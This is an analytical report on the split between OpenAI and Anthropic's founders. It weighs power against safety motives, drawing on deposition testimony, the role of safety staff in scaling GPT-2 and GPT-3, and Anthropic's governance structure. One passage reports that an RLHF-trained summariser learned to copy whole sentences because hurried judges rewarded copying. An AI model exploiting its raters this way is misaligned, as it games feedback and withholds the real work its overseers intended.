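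The new company was also already partly planned while he was bargaining. According to 量子位, the future founders were discussing which researchers to take, where to raise money and how many graphics chips they would need. They called the exit negotiations "The Divorce". The talks covered how many employees Amodei's team could take and whether it could keep internal research material. Daniela led them with the group's lawyers.

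In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that described two types of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and addresses the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal mix would be 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

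The memo is evidence against the view that the split was only about status, because it concerns what an AI company should be for rather than who should run it. Amodei's description of OpenAI was also fair, since the company had started selling access to GPT-3 that June. But he was about to found a competitor when he wrote it, so the memo may have been partly a pitch for the new company. The 75 percent figure is hard to hold anyone to without knowing whether it refers to staff, spending or computing power.

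### Sutskever and Murati under oath

On 1 October 2025 Sutskever gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawyers questioned him about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors in 2023, when he wanted them to fire Altman. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one section was about Altman "pitting people against each other". In an entry headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", Sutskever complained that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

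OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had blamed Altman for something Amodei did. Sutskever replied that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions. He said he lacked "precise enough knowledge" of them, but his overall sense was that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

This is the best evidence that Amodei wanted more than a safeguard. It comes from Sutskever, who was no ally of Altman and had considered removing him for at least a year before the board acted. But Sutskever was a party to the quarrel, because as chief scientist he stood to lose authority over research if Amodei took charge of all of it. He also still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

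The testimony is also vague. Nobody in this exchange dated Amodei's demand, so Sutskever may have meant the talks of late 2020 or an earlier dispute. He admitted that other parts of the memo relied on second-hand information. His example of Altman setting Daniela against Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, came from Murati, as did his account of a dispute over the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." The lawyer didn't ask how he knew about Amodei's conditions, but his admission that he lacked precise knowledge is reason enough to treat his account with caution.

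A jury heard Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. But she said she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart. Murati now runs her own AI start-up.

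Murati's testimony supports the part of this view that concerns trust. Three years after the Amodeis left, executives were still complaining that Altman played them off against each other, so the trouble can't have been entirely the Amodeis' doing. But her testimony is less independent of Sutskever's than it looks, because most of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Altman's defenders can also point to the internal investigation after his return, which, according to The Decoder, cleared him of accusations that he had been manipulative and dishonest.

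Part of her testimony dealt directly with safety. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported her saying that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (Shopifreaks, 2026).

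This was apparently the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model ultimately went through the review, so the episode doesn't establish that OpenAI released anything unsafe. It does show how distrust among executives becomes a safety problem, because a review board can't do its job if a chief executive misinforms colleagues about which models it has to review.

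### Whether a fight over authority can be separate from a fight over safety

Whoever runs research at an AI laboratory has a lot of influence over which models it trains, how big they are, and how much computing power goes to safety work. For someone who thinks careless choices could lead to catastrophe, controlling research is itself a safety measure, and the inside strategy depends on much the same idea.

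A sincere safety advocate and a merely ambitious executive might behave similarly, since both would want to run research, keep rivals away from the most powerful models and influence the board. Evidence that Amodei sought power is therefore weak evidence that he did not care about safety.

Trust is just as hard to separate from safety. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes how Amodei thought Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and habit of telling people what they wanted to hear were immoral and dangerous to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary behaviour for a Silicon Valley executive. This difference would help explain why Murati could distrust Altman and still want him in charge, while Amodei left. Amodei has since given the lack of a shared vision and the lack of trust as a single reason for leaving, in a remark that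 appears in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*.

This argument can excuse almost any grab for power, because every leader who believes the stakes are enormous has a noble reason to want the top job. Altman and Brockman could equally have said that AGI would be safer in their hands. Sutskever testified that the person who ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and compared the choice to choosing between politicians.

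A more useful question is what Amodei would have settled for. If he mainly wanted safety, he should have been willing to accept a safeguard that somebody else controlled, whereas if he mainly wanted power, a better position with no new safeguard should have satisfied him, at least for a while.

By that standard, the anger over the Obama meeting and the demand for equal publicity fit only the power view, unless one argues, at a stretch, that a famous research chief is harder to overrule. The 2019 promotion also mostly fits the power view, because Amodei accepted a higher rank without any known safeguard. However, he may have concluded from the Microsoft deal that he needed a higher position to protect anything.

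Amodei's opposition to selling AGI to governments in 2017 is very hard to explain as ambition, since he considered quitting over the plan and would not have gained a position by defeating it. An argument from early 2016, before he joined OpenAI, also looks like a real disagreement about AI. At the group house where Amodei lived, Brockman said that AI's makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic predictions, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive points. Brockman later saw this conversation as an example of a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. The 75/25 memo also looks like evidence of a real disagreement, though Amodei was already on his way out by then.

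The fights over Brockman fit both explanations. According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, Amodei regarded Brockman as both power-hungry and reckless. If recklessness was the main objection, keeping him away from the GPT models was a precaution. But Brockman had asked to work on the project, which would not necessarily have let him decide how to train or release the models. The peer reviews are also ambiguous, because Hagey and Jin do not report which of Daniela's processes Brockman meant. An engineer waiting to launch may see a check on customers before they get access to a model as red tape, even if the person who designed it sees it as a safeguard.

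Amodei's conditions in late 2020 are the hardest to classify. A launch veto for the safety team would be a safeguard, removing Brockman would settle a feud, and reporting to the board could serve either purpose. OpenAI could have learned which mattered most to Amodei by offering him a veto held by someone else while keeping Brockman, but there is no sign that it made such an offer.

The power view also explains the Amodeis' departure better than it explains why others left with them. Nothing in the Journal's account suggests that Chris Olah or Tom Brown had lost a fight over rank. Loyalty or money could account for some of these departures. Dario Amodei's circle at OpenAI was close enough to have a nickname, "the pandas", and founding a company can make people rich. But Paul Christiano left at about the same time to start a nonprofit, and he did not stand to gain a share in the Amodeis' new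 company. Many of the colleagues who stayed saw the exit as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, attributes the siblings' departure to differences over how to run an AI start-up given the technology's pace and risks, which is a dispute about both authority and safety.

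Even if the quarrels did cause the split, they matter for the strategy of influence from within, because concerned insiders need allies as well as good arguments. By 2020 Amodei had used up much of his standing in disputes over keeping Brockman off a project and getting proper credit. The people he asked for a safety veto had fought him for two years over other things, and they had good reason to wonder whether this was another bid for control.

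## The view that safety staff sped up what they feared

Dario Amodei's group usually got its way on research, although in the explanations so far it failed to do so on contracts and product launches. Between 2017 and 2020, people who later left OpenAI led or co-led its work on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3, and helped develop RLHF. If large language models brought dangerous AI closer, these staff did harm before any of them resigned, through the kind of influence that supporters of the inside strategy had wanted them to have.

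### What the leavers built

RLHF came first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. The paper gave a safety reason for the work: an AI system that pursues a simple substitute for a complicated goal may do something nobody wanted.

Amodei then wanted to try the method on language. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, he told her in 2019 that his team needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". GPT-1 was too limited, with about 100 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Radford, who had created it, collected more data while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. The result was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

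GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Hao reports that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, and that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually, but Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him.

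The staff who left had played a large part in the main papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to a smaller version of GPT-2. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how models improve with size, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. Jared Kaplan, of Johns Hopkins University, worked part-time at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

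| Paper | Authors who left in 2020–2021 | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, on RLHF | Christiano, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei | Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, all of DeepMind |
| Ziegler and colleagues, on RLHF for language | Brown, Amodei, Christiano | Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Radford, Geoffrey Irving |
| Kaplan and colleagues, on scaling laws | Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Brown, Amodei | Benjamin Chess, Rewon Child, Scott Gray, Radford, Wu |
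| Brown and colleagues, on GPT-3 | Brown, Ben Mann, Kaplan, Amanda Askell, Henighan, Jack Clark, McCandlish, Amodei | Radford, Sutskever and 21 more |

The GPT-3 paper lists what each person contributed, which is better evidence of their role than their name on the paper alone. Amodei "designed and led the research". Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used the scaling laws to help decide its size and data. Brown and Mann helped build and train it. But Clark led the analysis of its ethical effects, and Askell helped run the tests with human judges, so not all eight were working to make the model more capable.

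### A forecast that was also a recipe

Researchers measure a language model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data and training time are not the limit, loss depends on the number of parameters, N, by a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 percent. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, an increase that lowers the loss by about 30 percent under the same formula.

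The gain of five percent per doubling was small but very steady, and the researchers saw no sign of the trend ending at the largest sizes they tested. An executive considering spending millions of dollars on a bigger model could therefore estimate in advance how much better it would predict text, though not which new abilities it would have.

The paper also advised that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that a developer could match GPT-3 for about a third of the computing cost by following scaling laws published later instead.

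### Why they thought larger models would help

In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published, Amodei said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that smaller ones "weren't smart enough" for RLHF. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he similarly describes GPT-2 and GPT-3 as by-products of safety research, because RLHF did not work on models the size of GPT-1.

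The 2019 experiments partly support him. Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 human comparisons to teach a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style, and judges preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because hurried judges rewarded copying as a sign of accuracy. A team that wanted to study how people could supervise AI on difficult tasks had good reason to want a stronger model.

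That is a better argument for GPT-2 than for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues didn't use RLHF, and presented GPT-3 as a test of whether a much larger model could learn tasks from a few examples. Papers often leave out deeper motives, but "the whole reason" is hard to believe of a project that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever supported for their own reasons.

The argument also has no obvious stopping point, because a safety team whose methods don't work yet can always ask for a bigger model. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post defending his work, Christiano admitted that he had miscalculated by a factor of about 100. He had expected more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to produce interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3.

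Forecasting was another motive. In the Anthropic conversation, Chris Olah recalled that the scaling work took place within the safety team because its members thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed. But the forecasts had to be published to persuade anyone outside OpenAI, and publishing them showed competitors how to build better models.

Hao reports that after GPT-2, Amodei also argued for scaling as fast as possible but not releasing the results immediately, so that OpenAI would have time to make its models safe while it was ahead. *Gods and Demons* describes his view as accelerating the development of AI while holding back its adoption. This plan required OpenAI to keep its lead and Altman to be patient. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 the month after it published the GPT-3 paper.

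Finally, some staff worried about a "hardware overhang". If developers held back while chips kept improving, somebody could later use all that computing power at once, and AI would advance too suddenly for society to adapt. Christiano came to think this effect was real, and guessed that if AI had progressed more slowly, the harm from the overhang would have outweighed the benefit of the extra safety research. Critics reply that building large models increases demand for chips, so manufacturers make more of them. Altman also used the overhang argument, which is convenient for anyone who wants to move fast.

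### The case that they did harm

Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes the harshest version of the charge. Ellen argues that Anthropic's founders "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists" from their time at OpenAI onwards. Ellen says they rapidly scaled up GPT models, published the methods and described the work as safety research. Ellen thinks they should have refused to scale after seeing GPT-1 and looked for allies to stop others, even if that meant leaving OpenAI sooner. Ellen also criticises their later decision to compete with OpenAI.

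In Ellen's view, the involvement of safety staff also made the danger harder to see. If people with no interest in safety had built GPT-3, others who worried about AI would have known to oppose them. Instead, many supported the builders as trusted friends.

Ellen calls the essay a countercase, not a balanced analysis. It depends on the strong premise that probably no one can ever control AGI well enough to keep it safe. If that is right, safety research achieves little and every month of acceleration is a loss. Someone who thinks the research might succeed has to weigh its benefits against the acceleration. Ellen also treats the opening of the 2017 RLHF paper as evidence that its authors cared mainly about useful agents, but the introduction that follows explicitly connects the method to concerns about AI systems with the wrong objectives.

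Hao's reporting supports a more modest charge. In *Gods and Demons* she writes that much of what made OpenAI famous and commercially successful "had begun as AI safety projects", including scaling laws, code generation and RLHF. Many people who feared AI came to feel that Altman had taken their work and turned it against their values. But the potential for commercial use was visible from the beginning. Ziegler and colleagues called learning from human judgements of language "a key to making RL practical and safe".

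GPT-2 may also have helped OpenAI raise the money for its later work. In early 2019, Microsoft's chief executive already favoured investing in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was unconvinced. According to Hao, OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle that April to show him an improved GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft then supplied the $1 billion and the supercomputer. If Gates could have stopped the investment, a model built partly for safety research helped secure funding for the race that safety staff feared. But Hao doesn't establish what Microsoft would have done without the demonstration, and other executives had their own reasons to invest.

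The acceleration view overlaps here with the complaint that insiders could only advise. The Decoder reports Amodei saying that although he led the GPT-3 project, people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release. He had the authority to build the most powerful language model in the world without being able to decide what OpenAI did with it. That may be worse than having no authority for someone who hopes to develop AI quickly and release it slowly.

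### Who else was on the same path

The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of network behind all these models. Radford had the idea of training one on large amounts of ordinary text, and a participant in the discussion of Christiano's post noted that this had "no relationship to alignment". Brown and colleagues credit Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in a prompt, and describe Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling. Neither Radford nor Sutskever left OpenAI in 2020 or 2021.

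Rivals were building larger models too. Before GPT-3, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had trained models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. OpenAI then went to 175 billion in a single step. The staff who left probably had more effect on the size of that step than on whether models grew, since Amodei insisted on the large increase when colleagues preferred to scale up gradually.

RLHF also had precursors. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with modern deep learning. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind, which could presumably have continued the work without OpenAI.

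DeepMind is a less independent comparison for language models. It finished Gopher, a model better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that colleagues had begun scaling up soon after he arrived in October 2019, although GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". But Irving had come from OpenAI, where he led the language-model RLHF work, and Hao reports that he brought a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind might still have built Gopher when it did if only Amodei's group had refused to scale, but it might have started later if all safety-minded researchers had refused, because Irving would have been among them.

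Google is harder to judge. Hao describes its research head, Jeff Dean, urging colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, and Google's leaders declining until ChatGPT frightened them. She concludes that before ChatGPT, no company other than OpenAI would spend such enormous sums on scaling. Yet Google had already trained at least two models in GPT-3's class by the time ChatGPT came out. It didn't need the example of a hit product from OpenAI to build them, though it was in much less of a hurry to sell them.

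The staff who left can't easily claim both that they were ahead of everyone and that their work made no difference, because the earlier they were, the more time they could have saved their competitors. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Dario Amodei described himself and his future co-founders as "among the first to recognize" the scaling laws. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the team was known for work such as GPT-3.

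### How many months

Ben Cottier made the most careful estimate in a study for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier put GPT-3's arrival 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates:

- The average trend in computing power pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. Cottier gave this 30 percent of the weight.
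- The most expensive models often used about ten times more computing power than the trend. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only two months early. This got 50 percent.
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards large language models about a year early. This got 20 percent.

More than seven of the 11 months come from the first estimate, although Cottier thought it less relevant than the second. Without it, the average falls to about five months. Cottier also warned that the true uncertainty was wider than the interval.

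The effect on competitors is closer to what the critics care about. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Rethink Priorities gives the same figures for how long another developer would have taken to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither paper. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but they didn't know how useful large language models were or how predictable the gains from scaling were until the leavers' papers showed them.

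The staff who left don't account for all of those six months. Excitement about GPT-3 grew most after people began posting examples from OpenAI's commercial service, a service Altman wanted, and Cottier could not separate the effect of that publicity from that of the papers. OpenAI also delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, partly to put off wide access. One senior employee remembered worrying during the delay that someone else would publish first, which suggests that people at OpenAI thought rivals were close.

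Estimates for RLHF are smaller and less firm. Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He put the effect of releasing ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, at one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of it to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Both based their guesses, made in early 2023, on rough figures for AI investment, and Christiano was defending his own work.

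Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT without RLHF. Christiano thought that training on well-written example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that people were impressed mostly because ChatGPT was free and easy to use. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially useless. Sydney would be good evidence if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but Habryka was relying on another forum user's guess that this was the case.

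More importantly, Christiano conceded that the best argument that safety staff had done harm concerned their part in training language models rather than their work on RLHF. On the available evidence, GPT-3 probably saved other laboratories several months. Ellen guessed that OpenAI as a whole brought about a product like ChatGPT at least a few years sooner, so her estimate includes the work of Altman, Radford, Sutskever and everyone else there.

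Replaceability also reduces the credit the leavers can claim. If another laboratory would have built something like GPT-3 within six months, safety researchers gained only about six months of access to such a model by building it themselves. They may have used that time well, but if they treat the harms as temporary because another laboratory would soon have caught up, they must treat the benefits as temporary too.

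How much those months mattered depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because so few people were then working to reduce AI risk. GPT-3 helped to change that. Hao reports that its improvement over GPT-2 convinced many people that the danger was urgent, and that effective altruist donors' funding for AI safety rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than double its earlier average. Some of the money came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed in November 2022.

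## The view that leaving was a product of the strategy

In early 2021, many of the staff who built GPT-3 took their knowledge of how to build such models to Anthropic, a company they controlled. Supporters of the inside strategy can count this as a success. On this view, the years at OpenAI gave Anthropic's founders practical experience of scaling, a team whose members trusted one another, and the reputation to raise money. The founders had also seen how a laboratory can fail to keep its safety promises, and could design Anthropic with those failures in mind.

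### How Anthropic began

The founders don't describe a long-standing plan. In the conversation Anthropic published, one co-founder said that "none of us wanted to found a company" and that they felt it was their duty. Another recalled that by 2020 they could see from GPT-3 and the scaling laws what was coming, and that they would soon reach a point of no return unless they acted together.

One co-founder did not want to leave. This person had gone to OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could focus on safety, and was unsure that more AI laboratories would be good for the world. After the group left, this co-founder argued for a long time that it should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research, but eventually accepted a company as the pragmatic choice. Other co-founders explained that the work needed a lot of capital.

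Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues negotiated their exit, resigned in late 2020, and founded Anthropic early the next year. Seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME.

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had no product to show them and instead listed the team's earlier research, most of it done at OpenAI, including GPT-3, the scaling laws and learning from human preferences. Amodei said the company would concentrate on research for the time being, and he later told Kahn (2025) that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money".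 The investors were mostly paying for the team and its knowledge, which is good evidence that the OpenAI years had been valuable.

However, several of these investors had other reasons to back the group. Perrigo links Tallinn and Moskovitz to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Moskovitz was also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, an early donor to OpenAI. Sam Bankman-Fried, another effective altruist, later put $500 million into Anthropic through his cryptocurrency firm FTX. The founders' record at OpenAI probably explains why people trusted them to train large models, but their friends and their known views on risk may have mattered as much in raising their first money.

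The team's mutual trust also began partly outside OpenAI. One co-founder had met Amodei and Jared Kaplan at 19, and later sat beside Amodei at Google. But the founders say that work on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 brought them all into close collaboration. Amodei told Fortune (*Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023) that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power and would also need safety work, and that its members "really trusted each other".

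Experience with scaling is the benefit that most clearly came from OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper was public, but few people had trained a model of that size.

### A company that could put safety first

Anthropic's founders chose to make it a public benefit corporation. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can sue them for neglecting stockholders' interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

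OpenAI had made a similar promise in its charter, but a charter is only a public statement. Anthropic put its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates the company, so directors can cite it if stockholders complain that caution cost them money. But directors decide how much weight to give the public, so the arrangement puts little extra pressure on a careless board. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that it was "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue.

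The founders therefore also had to decide who would choose the directors. At OpenAI in 2019, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the board that was supposed to supervise them. Anthropic planned to let outsiders choose some of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic asked lawyers to find faults in the design, and the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

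Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's outside counsel, so their account of it, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is well informed but not neutral. The Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Anthropic gave the Trust a class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three. The trustees must use that power to serve the company's public purpose while balancing it against profit. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data.

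Advance notice would have helped Amodei in 2019, when he found Microsoft's merger provision just as the deal was closing. But even with notice, Anthropic's trustees can't block a launch, which is the power Amodei had wanted for OpenAI's safety team. If the trustees objected to a new model, they could replace directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive, but by then the model might be on sale.

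Anthropic also tried to avoid a weakness in OpenAI's governance that became clear in November 2023, after Anthropic had set up the Trust. OpenAI's directors owed no duty to investors, and when they fired Altman, investors and staff with valuable shares forced them to take him back within five days. Anthropic's directors, including those the Trust elects, do owe duties to stockholders, so Israel thought they probably couldn't do anything as drastic. That makes Anthropic more stable, but it also makes the Trust less useful for stopping the company in an emergency.

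### Who can overrule the Trust

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental design, and made the required majority larger as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before Anthropic published the details, objected that the company had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the legal text, concluded instead that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust as long as its special stock existed. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what the company's lawyers had written about the failsafe.

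Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google, which had invested about $6 billion between them, could not use the failsafe because their shares had no votes. Withholding votes looks like a lesson from Microsoft's influence at OpenAI, but it is only a partial remedy, because an investor without votes can still bargain for a contract. Amodei described Microsoft's veto over mergers as a term in a contract.

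The founders took more control for themselves when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, set out five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in plainer terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
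| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but at most 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | A single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
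| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, but they would keep their Class F votes, which do not depend on how many other shares they own. If most of them can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. It disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left.

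Anthropic's founders now have binding power that they lacked at OpenAI, but a worried Anthropic research director who is not a founder would have to persuade the founders, the directors or the trustees. Amodei had complained that OpenAI depended on an untrustworthy chief executive. Anthropic has more checks on its leaders, but it still depends heavily on whether its seven founders are trustworthy.

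### The "side-by-side experiment"

In 2025, a moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Amodei how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was marketing. Amodei replied that his group had not felt OpenAI's leaders were taking the dangers seriously. He said the years since had been almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things. He cited Anthropic's early spending on interpretability, its method of training models on written principles, its delay of about six months in releasing its first model, and its responsible scaling policy, a commitment to stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous.

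People who distrusted OpenAI's leaders chose to leave, and they hired others who shared their views, so a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic lacks the random assignment of a real experiment. If Anthropic is more careful, that may be because careful people work there, and they might have made OpenAI more careful if they had stayed.

The comparison also leaves out the most important case, which is how OpenAI would have developed if Amodei's group had stayed. If OpenAI became less careful because they left, that damage would make Anthropic look better by comparison and make the decision to leave seem wise.

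The two companies also aren't separate. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and had moved to Mira Murati's start-up by the following February, according to Fortune (2025). Jan Leike also went from OpenAI to Anthropic. The companies compete for customers, so each affects how fast the other moves, and they borrow ideas. Amodei said that other companies had adopted scaling policies within months of Anthropic's, an effect he wants and calls a "race to the top". But the better it works, the more alike the companies become, and comparing them would then miss Anthropic's main achievement.

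It can also be hard to tell who copied whom. Jack Clark has said that other laboratories almost immediately cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic leadership conversation*, who had helped start similar tests in 2022, thought their team had come up with the idea but was not certain.

Nobody agreed in advance on what would count as a better outcome, and Amodei, who chose the examples, runs Anthropic, one of the two companies being compared. The companies' legal forms have since become more similar, because OpenAI's business is now also a public benefit corporation. Amodei's comparison helps identify differences between the companies, but it can't establish that leaving caused them.

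### Success after the fact

There is no evidence that anyone joined OpenAI intending to leave and start a better company. None of the hopes Open Philanthropy stated for its 2017 grant involved a rival laboratory. The strategy can hardly fail if it counts as a success both when insiders improve a company and when they give up on it and start another.

A supporter could reply that a benefit counts even if nobody planned it. People often take jobs to learn skills before they know how they will use them, and Open Philanthropy had likewise wanted to be in a position to react to events. This is a reasonable defence of taking a job at OpenAI, but it gives much less support to the claim that insiders can influence a company, because Amodei's group could have learned to train large models even if nobody at OpenAI had listened to them about safety.

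The strategy also had drawbacks. The founders gained their experience by building GPT-3, which probably helped other laboratories catch up sooner. OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded senior staff, and Anthropic's founding added another competitor. According to TIME, Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which had warned about a competitive race that left too little time for safety.

The founders answer that they can influence other companies only by competing with them. One co-founder argued that if Anthropic refused to build the technology, it would not show that the technology could be built safely. OpenAI had made much the same argument in its charter. Anthropic can be seen as trying the inside strategy on a larger scale, as a careful company within an industry rather than careful people within a company. The same doubts apply, because a company that has to keep up with its rivals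 may end up behaving like them.

### Staying, starting in 2016 or working independently

If the group had stayed, it would have had to work on terms that Amodei had already rejected. But its members would also have been at OpenAI in November 2023, when pressure from staff helped to bring Altman back. A dozen senior researchers on the board's side might have changed the result, or their own shares in OpenAI might have tempted them to join the campaign for his return. Leike, who came from DeepMind in January 2021, after Amodei's group had resigned, tried to work from inside. He took over the alignment team, but left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was then able to move to Anthropic, which is a point in favour of its founding. Safety researchers at OpenAI can threaten to resign more credibly if they can continue their work at another leading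 laboratory, although each departure leaves OpenAI with fewer of them.

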